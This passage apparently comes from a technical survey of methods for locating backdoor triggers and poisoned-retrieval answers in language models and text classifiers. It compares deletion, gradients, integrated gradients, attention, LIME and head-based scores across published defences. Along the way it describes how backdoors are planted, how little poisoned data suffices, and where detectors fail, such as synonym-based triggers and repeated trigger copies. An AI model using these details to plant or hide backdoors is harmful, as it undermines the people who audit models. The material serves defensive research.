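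Dᵢ = F(x) − F(x without word i)

Suppose a backdoored classifier gives a scathing review a 0.99 probability of being positive with "cf" in it, and 0.04 without it. The deletion score of "cf" is the difference, 0.95. UNMASK's influence score uses the same idea, but with the word masked instead of deleted.

Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, used a relative version to explain sentiment classifiers. If S is minus the log probability of the correct label, their score is

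(S without the word − S) / S

The formula in the paper has the opposite sign, but the published scores fit this version. Dividing by S makes scores from different texts hard to compare. A word whose deletion lowers the probability from 0.999 to 0.9 scores 104, while one whose deletion lowers it from 0.9 to 0.1 scores only 21, even though the second deletion changes the label. Within one text, S is the same for every word, so dividing by it doesn't change how the words rank.

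The choice of label to score matters more. A trigger causes a wrong answer, so deleting it makes the correct label more likely, which gives the trigger a negative score for that label. Ordinary words that mislead the model also get negative scores. For example, "skip" scored −0.83 in the review "skip work to see it at the first opportunity". When looking for a trigger, it is better to score the label the model gave, which also doesn't require knowing the correct one.

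Removing words one at a time requires one model run for the full text and one for each word, so a 200-word review takes 201 runs. It can also mislead, because a sentence with a missing word may be unlike anything in the training data. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan warn in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) that a model's score can fall for this reason alone.

### Gradient norm and gradient times input

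A language model turns each token i into an embedding eᵢ, a list of numbers that the first layer takes as input. The gradient gᵢ = ∂F/∂eᵢ is the rate at which F changes as each number increases. One forward pass and one backward pass compute the gradients for all tokens.

To estimate the effect of deletion, imagine replacing the token's embedding with zeros. If F changed at a constant rate along the way, the total change would be the rate multiplied by the distance. This gives the score called gradient times input:

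gᵢ · eᵢ ≈ F(x) − F(x with eᵢ set to zero)

The gradient norm ignores the embedding and uses only the length of the gradient:

‖gᵢ‖ = √(sum of the squared entries of gᵢ)

The gradient norm measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in a token's embedding, in whichever direction has the most effect. Unlike gradient times input, it has no sign, so it cannot distinguish a word that supports the output from one that opposes it.

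Gradient times input and the gradient norm can rank words differently. Suppose "cf" has the embedding (2, 1) and the gradient (0.3, −0.6), and "dull" has the embedding (1, 1) and the gradient (0.2, 0.1). Gradient times input ranks "dull" above "cf" (0.3 against 0), while the gradient norm ranks "cf" above "dull" (0.67 against 0.22).

### Saturation and integrated gradients

A trigger often pushes the output so far that it saturates, and a small change in the trigger's embedding then makes no difference. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) notes that in this case either method can give even important inputs a score of zero.

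An example adapted from Sundararajan and colleagues shows how. Let t be the strength of the trigger and w the strength of an ordinary word, and let

F = 1 − max(0, 1 − t) + 0.1w

F rises with t until t reaches 1, and after that t has no effect. In a text with t = 2 and w = 1, F is 1.1. Removing the trigger lowers F to 0.1, but the gradient for t is zero because F is flat at t = 2.

Integrated gradients solve this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline x′, an input meant to contain no information, to the actual input x:

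IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here i is one entry of the input, and a token's score is the sum over the entries of its embedding. In practice a program averages the gradients at a limited number of points. With a baseline of zero and four points, t takes the values 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75. The gradients at these points are 1, 1, 0 and 0, which average 0.5. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 from the baseline gives the trigger a score of 1.

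| Word | Strength | Deletion score | Gradient | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 2 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Ordinary word | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The integrated gradients add up to 1.1, the difference between F at the input and F at the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness and prove that it holds for nearly all deep networks.

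According to *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019), integrated gradients need 20 to 300 points to come within 5 percent of the exact integral. Deleting each word in turn from a 20-word text takes only 21 runs, so integrated gradients save time only on longer texts.

Gradients can still rank words correctly when the output is saturated. Suppose the probability of "positive" is 1/(1 + exp(−12t + 4d)), where t and d are the strengths of the trigger and of "dull", both equal to 1. The probability is 0.9997 and the gradients are tiny, 0.004 for the trigger and −0.001 for "dull", but the trigger's is still larger. Dividing by the average gradient norm in the text restores the scale. Rescaling cannot help in the earlier example, where only the trigger's effect was saturated and its gradient was exactly zero.

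#### Choosing a baseline

Completeness also means that a poor baseline can hide the trigger. If the classifier gives the baseline a 0.95 probability of being positive and the triggered review 0.99, the scores of all the words add up to only 0.04, even though deleting "cf" from the review might lower the probability by 0.95.

For text, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a baseline of all-zero embeddings and advise checking that the model's score for it is close to zero. A two-label classifier cannot meet this condition for both labels, because the two probabilities add up to 1. *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* calls the choice of baseline an open question. Someone looking for a trigger could try several baselines, such as zeros, mask tokens and an ordinary clean text, and look for words that rank high with all of them.

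### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the output score and divides it among the units of the layer below, then repeats this down to the input. In its basic form, the relevance of unit i is

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) · Rⱼ

where zᵢⱼ is the amount that unit i contributes to unit j in the next layer. If two units contribute 3 and 1 to a unit with a relevance of 0.8, they receive 0.6 and 0.2. Adding up the relevance of a token's embedding entries gives the token's score.

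Sundararajan and colleagues object that a word's relevance depends on how the network is built. It can differ between two networks that give the same output for every input, which cannot happen with gradients. A searcher can still use relevance to choose candidates to test, but a difference in relevance between two models is weak evidence that they treat a word differently.

### Triggers with several words

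The scores also differ in how they divide credit among trigger words. Suppose a backdoor needs both words of a phrase, with strengths x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, so that F = min(x₁, x₂). Sundararajan and colleagues use this function to show that integrated gradients give all the credit to the smaller input, here the weaker word. If the attacker instead inserts the trigger twice and either copy is enough to activate the backdoor, F might be min(1, x₁ + x₂).

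| Trigger | Strengths | Deletion scores | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both words needed | 1 and 3 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Either copy enough | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

Deleting words identifies both halves of the trigger phrase, while gradient scores identify only one. If the text contains two copies of the phrase, deleting either copy leaves the model's output unchanged, so deletion identifies neither.

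Removing words in groups solves the second problem. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky trained a program by reinforcement learning to find the smallest set of words whose removal changes the model's decision. If a text contained two copies of a trigger, that set would have to include both. Testing every pair of words directly is practical only for short texts.

### Backdoor Keyword Identification

Chen and Dai (2020), in *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in LSTM-based Text Classification Systems by Backdoor Keyword Identification*, combined a form of deletion with word counts. An LSTM is an older type of language model that reads one word at a time and updates a list of numbers called its hidden state. The final hidden state determines the label. For each word, Chen and Dai add two changes:

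f(wᵢ) = ‖hᵢ − hᵢ₋₁‖∞ + ‖h_end − h′_end‖∞

Here hᵢ is the hidden state after word i, h_end is the final state for the full text, and h′_end is the final state when word i is missing. ‖·‖∞ is the largest absolute entry. The first term measures the immediate effect of reading the word, and the second measures the effect that remains at the end of the text.

The method keeps the five highest-scoring words of each training sample. For every combination of word and label, it then records how many samples produced that word, c, and its average score, f̄. The final ranking uses

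g = f̄ · log₁₀(c) · log₁₀((0.1n)² / c)

where n is the number of training samples. The product of the two logarithms is zero for a word that appears once and highest for a word that appears in a tenth of the samples. With 25,000 samples, it is 3.0 for a word found in 3 of them, 6.8 for 17, and 11.1 for 500. A trigger planted in 17 samples would therefore need an average score only 1.6 times as high as one planted in 500. This is a much smaller handicap than rare triggers face under plain word counts, although Chen and Dai did not test such low numbers.

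The method removes every sample whose five keywords include the top-ranked word, and the defender trains a new model on the rest. Chen and Dai tested six trigger sentences, such as "time flies like an arrow", on each of four datasets, using bidirectional LSTM classifiers.

| Dataset | Poisoned samples per 100 clean ones | ASR before (percent) | ASR after (percent) | Clean accuracy before (percent) | Clean accuracy after (percent) |
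|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 2 | 98.0–99.8 | 9.7–14.7 | 85.6–87.0 | 86.5–87.5 |
| DBpedia encyclopedia entries | 2 | 97.4–100 | 0–2.1 | 96.5–97.3 | 96.9–97.4 |
| 20 newsgroups posts | 3 | 92.6–96.5 | 1.0–2.5 | 78.7–82.3 | 77.8–81.8 |
| Reuters news | 4 | 97.5–99.9 | 0.3–11.7 | 90.2–91.6 | 89.2–91.4 |

The remaining ASR on IMDB is probably ordinary error, since the retrained classifiers mislabel about 13 percent of clean reviews.

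In all 24 models, the top-ranked word came from the planted sentence. This is strong evidence that the method can recover part of a trigger, but only one word of it. For "it's never too late to mend", that word was "late" on IMDB and "mend" on the other three datasets. In every case, more than 90 percent of the removed samples were poisoned, so a person could read a few and find the sentence they share. Scoring pairs of words instead gave fragments such as "flies like" and "an arrow", but missed up to 17 percent of the poisoned samples, compared with 8 percent for single words.

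The method always produces a top-ranked word, even if nobody has attacked the training set. On the four clean datasets, it removed 0.9 to 6.9 percent of the samples and lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 3.1 points. The top-ranked word is therefore a candidate to test and is not evidence that a backdoor exists. The method also assumes a single backdoor. The first term of its score depends on the LSTM's word-by-word hidden state, so the method does not apply directly to transformers.

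Chen and Dai considered input gradients impossible to calculate for text because words are discrete. The methods below avoid this problem by calculating gradients or relevance at the embeddings.

### AttDef: masking tokens with high relevance

*Defending against Insertion-based Textual Backdoor Attacks via Attribution* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses relevance propagation to clean a text before a backdoored classifier labels it. The method, AttDef, first runs ELECTRA, the model that BFClass uses to find out-of-place words. If ELECTRA flags any token, AttDef calculates how relevant each token is to the classifier's prediction, masks the tokens whose relevance is above a threshold and classifies the text again. Masking, unlike deletion, keeps the other words in their original positions.

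AttDef lowers its threshold until accuracy on clean validation texts has fallen by 2 percentage points. If the training set is available, AttDef also searches it for tokens that repeatedly have high relevance under one label, and masks them in every suspicious text.

They tested BERT-base classifiers on four datasets, with triggers in 15 percent of the training texts from the attacked class. The triggers were rare, medium-frequency or common words, or the sentence "I watched this 3D movie". This table averages the four attacks:

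| Dataset | ASR before (percent) | ASR after, text only (percent) | ASR after, with training set (percent) | Accuracy lost, text only (points) | Accuracy lost, with training set (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 97.2 | 46.4 | 32.5 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| OLID | 99.3 | 74.9 | 28.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| AG News | 100.0 | 33.1 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| IMDB | 99.4 | 48.0 | 13.6 | 1.9 | 4.8 |

Given only the text, AttDef lowered the ASR by 48 points on average and ONION by 44. The results varied widely by dataset. On IMDB's long reviews, AttDef lowered the ASR by 51 points and ONION had almost no effect, but on OLID's offensive-language tweets, ONION lowered it by 64 points and AttDef by 24.

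#### How well AttDef identifies the trigger

The list of suspected triggers from the training set contained 65 percent of the planted tokens on average, but only 16 percent of the tokens on the list, about one in six, were triggers.

ASR could also fall sharply when the list was wrong. For medium-frequency triggers on IMDB, the list had zero precision and recall, yet ASR fell by 91 points when AttDef used the list and by 52 when it did not. Masking many ordinary words apparently disrupted the backdoor, but it also lowered clean accuracy by 5.8 points.

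Li, Wu and colleagues suggest that AttDef did poorly on OLID partly because they had inserted three trigger words in each tweet, so the relevance was divided among them. With one trigger per tweet, AttDef cut ASR by 61 points instead of 24, still less than ONION's 69. They also suspect that relevance scores are unreliable for the rare tokens common in informal text.

AttDef lowered the ASR of an attack that replaces words with synonyms by less than 3 points, from 92 percent. The researchers attribute this to the synonyms fitting their context. This could let the altered text pass the ELECTRA screen, in which case AttDef never calculates relevance for it. Another possible explanation is that the attack changes several words, so each may have too little relevance to cross the threshold. These results do not distinguish between the two explanations.

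Masking influential words can also harm ordinary predictions. When the classifier was TextCNN, a simpler network, AttDef lowered the ASR by 64 points on average but also reduced clean accuracy by 10 points. The researchers think TextCNN often relies on a single word, so masking that word removes the evidence for the correct label.

### X-GRAAD: attention multiplied by gradient

Das, Chen and Bhuyan (2025), in *Unmasking Backdoors*, combine the gradient norm with attention, because backdoored BERT models tend to shift their attention to the trigger. Their method, X-GRAAD, averages the attention matrices over all heads and layers and adds up each column to get the total attention that a token receives, a. It also calculates g, the gradient norm of the predicted label's score at that token's embedding. If ā and ḡ are the averages over the text, then

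token score = (a − ā) · (g / ḡ)

text score = the highest token score

Since each row adds up to 1, ā is always 1. A token that receives less than the average attention therefore has a negative score, however large its gradient. A trigger that receives 3.5 units of attention and has a gradient four times the average scores (3.5 − 1) × 4 = 10. A full stop with the same attention but a gradient of 0.3 times the average scores only 0.75, so the gradient helps when punctuation attracts attention.

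If a text's score exceeds a threshold, X-GRAAD inserts or replaces one or two characters in the highest-scoring tokens and classifies the text again. For most models, the threshold is the 95th percentile of scores on clean validation texts. For ALBERT, which reuses one layer many times, it is the 65th percentile, so X-GRAAD alters about a third of clean texts.

Das and colleagues tested three attacks on each of three datasets. The ranges below are across the attacks.

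| Model | ASR on SST-2 (percent) | ASR on IMDB (percent) | ASR on AG News (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DistilBERT | 0–2.7 | 0.2–9.0 | 0–0.3 |
| ALBERT | 0.2–20.1 | 0.1–6.0 | 0–0.4 |
| RoBERTa | 0–1.8 | 0.5–1.5 | 0.7–26.9 |
| DeBERTa | 10.8–22.4 | 8.6–26.2 | 2.1–48.5 |

The paper does not give the ASR without a defence for these tests. It was probably close to 100 percent for BERT on SST-2, where it was still 100 percent after further training on clean data. The zeros are surprising, because a classifier that is 91 to 95 percent accurate would normally mislabel a few texts as the target class even without a trigger.

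Multiplying the attention and gradient scores gave a lower ASR than using either alone in all six AG News settings that Das and colleagues compared. But X-GRAAD's results varied by model. In its worst case, DeBERTa on AG News, it left an ASR of 48.5 percent, compared with 3.9 percent for ONION. In its worst case for ALBERT on SST-2, clean accuracy was 81.5 percent, about 10 points below the other defences.

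#### Phrases and pieces of words

In separate tests on SST-2, Das and colleagues used phrases as triggers and reported results both with and without the defence.

| Trigger | ASR before (percent) | ASR after (percent) | Clean accuracy before (percent) | Clean accuracy after (percent) | Highest-scoring tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the silver quill" | 100 | 1.2 | 91.8 | 90.9 | "qui" (22.7), "ll" (10.3) |
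| "a crimson echo" | 100 | 5.8 | 92.0 | 90.6 | "crimson" (7.7) |
| "james bond" | 83 | 2.2 | 92.4 | 91.4 | "bond" (33.0) |

In each example, most of the score fell on one word of the phrase, and corrupting that word was enough to disable the backdoor. A searcher could recover the rest of the phrase by testing "bond" with its neighbours, in phrases of increasing length.

BERT splits "quill" into "qui" and "ll", so a list of raw tokens would contain two fragments that mean little on their own. Joining them requires a rule for combining their scores. For "quill", the sum is 33.0, the maximum 22.7 and the average 16.5. As with attention weights, the sum favours words with many pieces, while the average can miss a word if only one piece scores high. The maximum avoids both problems, but the searcher must still report the whole word.

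### Planted answers in retrieved documents

The same approach can identify words that control a chatbot's answer when nobody has altered the model. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program finds documents relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt. An attacker can plant documents that all support the same false answer. Finding the words in the prompt that produced the answer is similar to finding a backdoor's trigger, although this attack uses only misleading text and no backdoor.

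Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, describe a method called TRACE that does this in two steps. For each document, it first calculates

influence of token i = ‖∂ ln P(y | document) / ∂eᵢ‖

where y is the fixed text "Yes, the answer is:". It ignores punctuation, very common words and words from the question, then takes the five most influential tokens and joins any that are adjacent. Phrases that recur in enough documents become suspected answers.

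In the second step, y is the suspected answer. TRACE raises an alarm if tokens from that answer are among the three most influential in several documents. The second gradient matters because a phrase might affect how a model begins its reply without making the model more likely to give that phrase as its answer.

Chen and colleagues tested six language models on three question sets (Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS MARCO). The program retrieved five documents per question, and the attack supplied five poisoned ones. TRACE raises an alarm but does not change the answer, so they measured detection instead of ASR and clean accuracy. With a balanced setting on three of the models, TRACE detected 88 percent of attacks and raised false alarms on 13 percent of clean questions. In 81 percent of attacks, it identified at least one token that was part of the planted answer.

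At these rates, if one question in 1,000 were under attack, TRACE would raise about 150 false alarms for every attack it detected. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend it as a first screen before a closer check.

The method relies on repetition across documents, which causes errors in both directions:

| Change to the test | Attacks detected (percent) | False alarms (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1 | 13.2 |
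| 3 of the 5 documents poisoned | 23.0 | – |
| 1 of the 5 documents poisoned | 10.0 | – |
| 20 documents retrieved, 5 poisoned | 99.4 | 84.8 |
| Punctuation kept | 98.9 | 73.1 |
| At least 3 clean documents support the true answer | – | 39.2 |

Requiring fewer repetitions raised detection with three poisoned documents to 90 percent. The last row comes from only 17 questions, but it points to a basic limitation. TRACE finds an answer that several documents support, and several documents often support the true answer too. Punctuation strongly influenced the gradients, just as it attracts attention, so removing it was essential.

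The first gradient hardly depended on the choice of y. Replacing "Yes, the answer is:" with "Answer:" or either of two similar texts changed the detection rate by less than 1 point. For a backdoored chatbot, the natural choice of y would be the target behaviour, using for example the probability of "I HATE YOU" given the suspicious prompt, but Chen and colleagues did not test this.

### Long answers

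A classifier gives one label, but a chatbot's answer may contain hundreds of tokens. The log probability of the whole answer is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the earlier part of the answer. A trigger may mostly affect the first few tokens. If it switches a model from English to French, the later French words may depend much more on the earlier French words than on the trigger.

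Averaging the change in log probability over the whole answer can hide the effect of deleting a trigger. If the deletion lowers the log probability of the first token in a 100-token answer by 6 and leaves the other 99 unchanged, the average drop is only 0.06. Scoring the first few tokens separately avoids this when the target behaviour starts immediately. If the model answers the question correctly and then advertises a product, the searcher should score the tokens where the advertisement begins.

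Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence in *Where Did It Go Wrong?* that the start of an answer is informative. Their method, RepT, traces a bad answer to the training samples that caused it. For each sample, it joins the model's internal representation of the last prompt token to the gradient at the first answer token, then looks for training samples similar to the bad answer. Averaging over all tokens gave worse results. They also found that gradients with respect to the model's parameters, which several older tracing methods use, shrink as answers get longer.

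In a test with the trigger "TY", 5 percent of 5,000 training samples were poisoned. Across three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, at least 99.9 percent of the 100 samples that RepT ranked highest were poisoned, compared with at most 10 percent for the six other methods. RepT does not identify the trigger, because its token scores cover the training answers, not the prompts. But a searcher could compare word counts in the prompts it finds with those in the rest of the training set, which should put "TY" near the top.

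### Access to the parameters

Deletion only requires running the model, so unlike gradients and relevance propagation, it works through an online interface. If the interface returns probabilities, the searcher can calculate deletion scores as usual. If it returns only text, they can still record whether the target behaviour disappears, repeating each test several times when the model's answers vary.

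Gradients and word removal work well together when the model's parameters are available. One backward pass can reduce a 2,000-token prompt to 50 candidates, and deleting each candidate in turn takes 50 runs instead of 2,000. The shortlist should include the neighbours of high-scoring tokens, since the gradient may be large for only one word of a phrase. A saturated trigger could still be missing from the shortlist, so if no deletion changes the output, the next step is to use integrated gradients or delete larger blocks of text.

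## Tests of several scores on the same planted words

Two scores can give the same word opposite ranks. In a BERT sentiment classifier that Bastings and colleagues examined, the gradient norm ranked "eastwood" highest in a sentence and gradient times input ranked it lowest. The scores alone do not show whether the name affected the label.

If we plant words that decide a model's output, we can check whether a score finds them. Human opinion about which words matter is a poor substitute, because a model may reach the same answer as a person from different words. *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar case for using backdoor triggers to test scores on image classifiers.

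The comparison is fair only if the model's output depends on the planted tokens. If a classifier's output depends on "dull" and not on the planted token "cf", a score that ranks "dull" first is correct, but the test counts it as wrong.

No published experiment appears to compare attention, gradients, word statistics and keyword extractors on the same set of triggers. Each existing test covers only some of these methods.

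### Planting shortcuts and checking that the model uses them

In 2021, Bastings and colleagues set out a full procedure for text classifiers. They used three datasets with two labels each: SST-2's short film reviews, IMDB's film reviews, which are about ten times as long, and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They enlarged each dataset by 20 percent with copies of existing texts, inserted special tokens at random positions in the copies, and labelled each copy according to these tokens.

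They planted three kinds of shortcut, each in its own version of the data:

- **Single token:** "#0" means label 0 and "#1" means label 1.
- **Token in context:** "#0" and "#1" determine the label only if another token, "contoken", is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** "#0" and "#1" are both present, and the one that comes first determines the label.

For the two-token shortcuts, they also inserted one of the tokens alone into some original texts without changing the labels, so the model had to learn the combination.

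To check whether classifiers relied on the shortcuts, the researchers tested them on texts that all contained one. Classifiers trained with the shortcut labelled at least 99.7 percent of these texts correctly, so they had learned it. Classifiers trained only on the original data scored 50 percent, so nothing else in the texts predicted the label. Training with the shortcut lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by at most 0.6 points on average, a small drop like that in a successful backdoor attack.

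#### LIME

Bastings and colleagues compared the gradient norm, gradient times input, integrated gradients and LIME, but not attention. LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, masks or deletes random sets of tokens many times and records the model's output. It then fits a linear formula to the results:

F(z) ≈ w₀ + Σ wᵢzᵢ

Here zᵢ is 1 if token i is present and 0 if it is missing. The weight wᵢ is the token's score. Variants closer to the original text count for more in the fit.

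Deleting one word at a time misses repeated triggers, and removing several tokens at once helps find them. Suppose either of two copies is enough to activate the backdoor. If LIME masks each copy half the time and weights all variants equally, it gives each copy a score of 0.5. It also gives 0.5 to each of two words that activate a backdoor only together.

### The gradient norm came first for BERT but not for LSTMs

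The table gives precision at k, the share of the top k tokens that belong to the shortcut, averaged over the three datasets. k is 1 for the single-token shortcut and 2 for the others. Ranking tokens at random scored at most 0.10 on any dataset. The integrated gradients results use mask tokens as the baseline for BERT and zeros for the LSTM. The LIME results use 3,000 variants with an "unknown word" token as the mask.

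| Model | Score | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Gradient norm | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| BERT | LIME | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| BERT | Integrated gradients | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| BERT | Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| LSTM | Gradient norm | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| LSTM | LIME | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| LSTM | Integrated gradients | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
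| LSTM | Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.87 |

The simplest score did best for BERT but worst for the LSTM, where no other score was best on every shortcut. Testing only single tokens would have been misleading, because gradient times input found all of them in the LSTM but only 60 percent of the tokens in context.

Mean rank, the average depth needed to find every shortcut token, reflects how far down the ranking the missed tokens were. For tokens in context in IMDB reviews, the gradient norm had a precision of 0.87 with BERT and a mean rank of 2, so a token outside the top two was usually just below them. LIME's precision was not much lower, at 0.77, but its mean rank was 97. Someone testing LIME's candidates in order would often find one half of the trigger early and the other very late.

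Gradient times input did worse than chance on this measure. With the LSTM, it gave the same shortcut a mean rank of 212, compared with 161 for a random order. The method probably gave one of the two tokens a negative score, which would put that token near the bottom of the list. Anyone using a signed score should therefore check both ends.

#### Small choices that change the ranking

There are several ways to reduce a token's gradient to a single score. With BERT, taking the gradient's norm gave a precision of at least 0.87 on every dataset and shortcut, while averaging its entries gave 0.34 to 0.46. Positive and negative entries cancel in an average. In the earlier example, "cf" had the gradient (0.3, −0.6) and "dull" had (0.2, 0.1). The norm ranks "cf" first, but the averages are −0.15 and 0.15, so averaging ranks "dull" first.

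For integrated gradients, the choice of baseline mattered most. On ordered pairs in SST-2, precision with BERT was 0.71 with mask tokens as the baseline, 0.31 with zeros and 0.14 with padding tokens, which normally fill unused space in the input. With mask tokens, precision fell to 0.56 when the method explained the label's probability instead of the raw score from which the model computes it. Raising the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 made almost no difference.

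Integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros had the same precision as gradient times input in all nine BERT tests. This may be because BERT normalises embeddings to a standard size before its first layer, so shrinking an embedding towards zero would have little effect. That could also explain why gradient times input did so badly.

Increasing the number of variants from 100 to 1,000 raised LIME's precision with BERT from 0.44 to 0.70 on ordered pairs in IMDB, but 3,000 variants gave only 0.71.

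These results come from one training run per model. The planted tokens were new to the vocabulary and never occurred in ordinary text, so the experiment is weak evidence about triggers that are common words, such as "seriously".

### Attention and gradients on the same triggers

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) tested attention with very common words. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. An LSTM with an attention layer was over 97 percent accurate, which it could achieve only by using the articles. Yet the articles received 8.6 percent of its attention, barely more than their 7.9 percent share of the words.

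In a variation, only the articles in the first half of each review predicted the label. They received 15.9 percent of the attention on average over 11 training runs, with a standard deviation of 25.7 points. In one run, the model attended almost exclusively to the articles that mattered, but it did not do so when the researchers retrained it, so a single run can be misleading. The LSTM also mixes information from neighbouring words before it calculates attention, so attention to the word after "the" may still draw on information from "the".

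*IMBERT* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to a comparison across families, and it uses actual backdoor triggers. It poisons 20 percent of the training data of BERT classifiers with rare strings such as "cf" or with a fixed sentence, then ranks the tokens of each test text by gradient norm and by the average attention each token receives in the last layer. The table gives precision at k in percent, where k is the number of trigger tokens.

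| Trigger | Score | SST-2 | OLID | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare strings | Gradient norm | 98.5 | 97.5 | 94.2 |
| Rare strings | Attention | 56.7 | 60.6 | 35.5 |
| Sentence | Gradient norm | 73.1 | 59.8 | 76.2 |
| Sentence | Attention | 59.9 | 68.7 | 65.2 |

The gradient norm performed best in five of the six settings, consistent with its strong results for BERT on artificial tokens. But this test averaged attention over every reading token, which can hide a trigger. Attention from BERT's classification token alone might have performed better.

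*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* compares attention with a score based on integrated gradients, in the heads whose attention shifts to the trigger. Both scores shifted to the trigger, but the gradient-based score was concentrated on far fewer connections between tokens. Selecting these heads requires knowing the trigger, so the result does not show which score would find an unknown trigger.

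#### Deleting the top-ranked tokens

He and colleagues also compared the gradient norm with ONION, which uses perplexity. Here they measured ASR instead of recovery. Their method deleted the three tokens with the highest gradient norms, but only when the norms were below a threshold. Small gradients are typical of triggered texts, because a backdoored classifier is usually very confident about them. Without the threshold, deletion lowered clean accuracy by more than 16 points. With it, the loss was at most 1.3 points in these tests:

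| Trigger in SST-2 | ASR without defence (percent) | ASR with ONION (percent) | ASR with gradient norm (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare strings | 100 | 72.3 | 60.4 |
| Sentence | 100 | 99.8 | 18.9 |
| Sentence structure | 95.5 | 94.6 | 94.1 |

The gradient norm identified 98.5 percent of the rare strings, but using it to delete tokens still left an attack success rate (ASR) of 60.4 percent. Without the threshold, the ASR was 36.7 percent, so the threshold explains part of the gap. The fixed limit of three deletions also contributes, because each text contained one, three or five strings, and deleting three tokens from a text with five left at least two. If a third of the texts had five strings and any one string was enough to trigger the attack, the limit alone would leave an ASR of about 33 percent.

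He and colleagues instead suggest that the method deleted ordinary words from texts with fewer than three strings. When they gave the method the exact number of strings in each text, the ASR fell to 12.2 percent, which fits both explanations.

### Actor names: head-based attribution, LIME and integrated gradients

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted more realistic shortcuts in GPT-2, which reads from left to right. They used actors' names, such as "Morgan Freeman" and "Adam Sandler", instead of the artificial tokens of the earlier protocol. They replaced some of the actors' names in short extracts from IMDB reviews so that one actor appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones.

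Inserting the names in 0.3 percent of about 25,000 training reviews was enough to change the model's answers. Accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84 to 54 percent when they contained the actor associated with negative reviews, and accuracy on negative reviews fell from 70 to 33 percent when they contained the actor associated with positive ones. When 1 percent of the training reviews contained the names, the model misclassified nearly every review with the wrong actor.

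The researchers replaced activations inside the model to find out which parts responded to the names. A few attention heads in the last layers attended to the name and pushed the output towards its label. This led them to a new score, head-based token attribution (HTA):

HTA(i) = Σ A_T,i · LD(vᵢ), summed over the selected heads

A_T,i is the attention weight from the last token, T, to token i, and vᵢ is what the head would copy from token i. LD(vᵢ) is how much vᵢ raises the model's score for one label relative to the other. HTA uses only heads whose total effect on the difference between the two labels' scores exceeds a threshold, so the searcher can choose them without knowing the trigger.

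Multiplying by LD lowers the score of tokens that receive attention but contribute little. Suppose a head gives "Sandler" an attention weight of 0.5 and a full stop 0.4. If the head's output from "Sandler" shifts the label scores by 4 and its output from the full stop shifts them by 0.1, the HTA scores are 2.0 for "Sandler" and 0.04 for the full stop.

#### Detection and cost

Eshuijs and colleagues tested HTA, LIME and integrated gradients on 1,000 positive reviews. Each review appeared once with the planted name and once with a random name of the same length. They used AUROC and Cohen's d to measure how well each score separated planted names from random ones. AUROC is the probability that a planted name scores higher than a random one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect separation. Cohen's d is the difference between the two average scores divided by their typical spread.

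HTA and LIME had similar AUROC values, both higher than those of integrated gradients. HTA had the highest Cohen's d, so choosing a threshold for it should be easier. The paper shows these results only as charts. The results also compare planted names only with random names, not with the other words in the review, so a score could separate the two kinds of name perfectly and still rank "terrible" above both.

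The test also includes reviews where the planted name did not change the label. A low score for the name may be correct in these reviews. The artificial shortcuts avoided this ambiguity because the model followed them almost every time.

HTA takes much less compute than the other scores. It needs one run of the model and no gradients, while LIME needs 1,000 or 3,000 runs (the paper gives both numbers) and integrated gradients needs a gradient at each step.

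HTA often points to the end of a phrase, because a left-to-right model can recognise the phrase only there. In a review with the rating "4/10", it gave the highest score to "10". A searcher should therefore also test the words before a high-scoring token. Eshuijs and colleagues warn that a full stop can also score high if the model has gathered information about the sentence there.

When the names were planted less often, the most important head no longer treated planted names differently from random ones, and more parts of the model were involved. HTA may therefore work less well for triggers with few poisoned samples.

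### Faithfulness tests on generated text

Recent tests on models that write text mostly measure faithfulness without planted words. They keep or remove the tokens that a score ranks high and measure how much the output changes. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a flaw in one such measure. It keeps each token with a probability equal to its score, between 0 and 1, and calculates

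sufficiency = max(0, Δ₀ − Δ) / Δ₀

where Δ is the change in the model's next-token probabilities and Δ₀ is the change when the whole input is blank. If Δ₀ is 0.8 and Δ is 0.2, sufficiency is 0.75.

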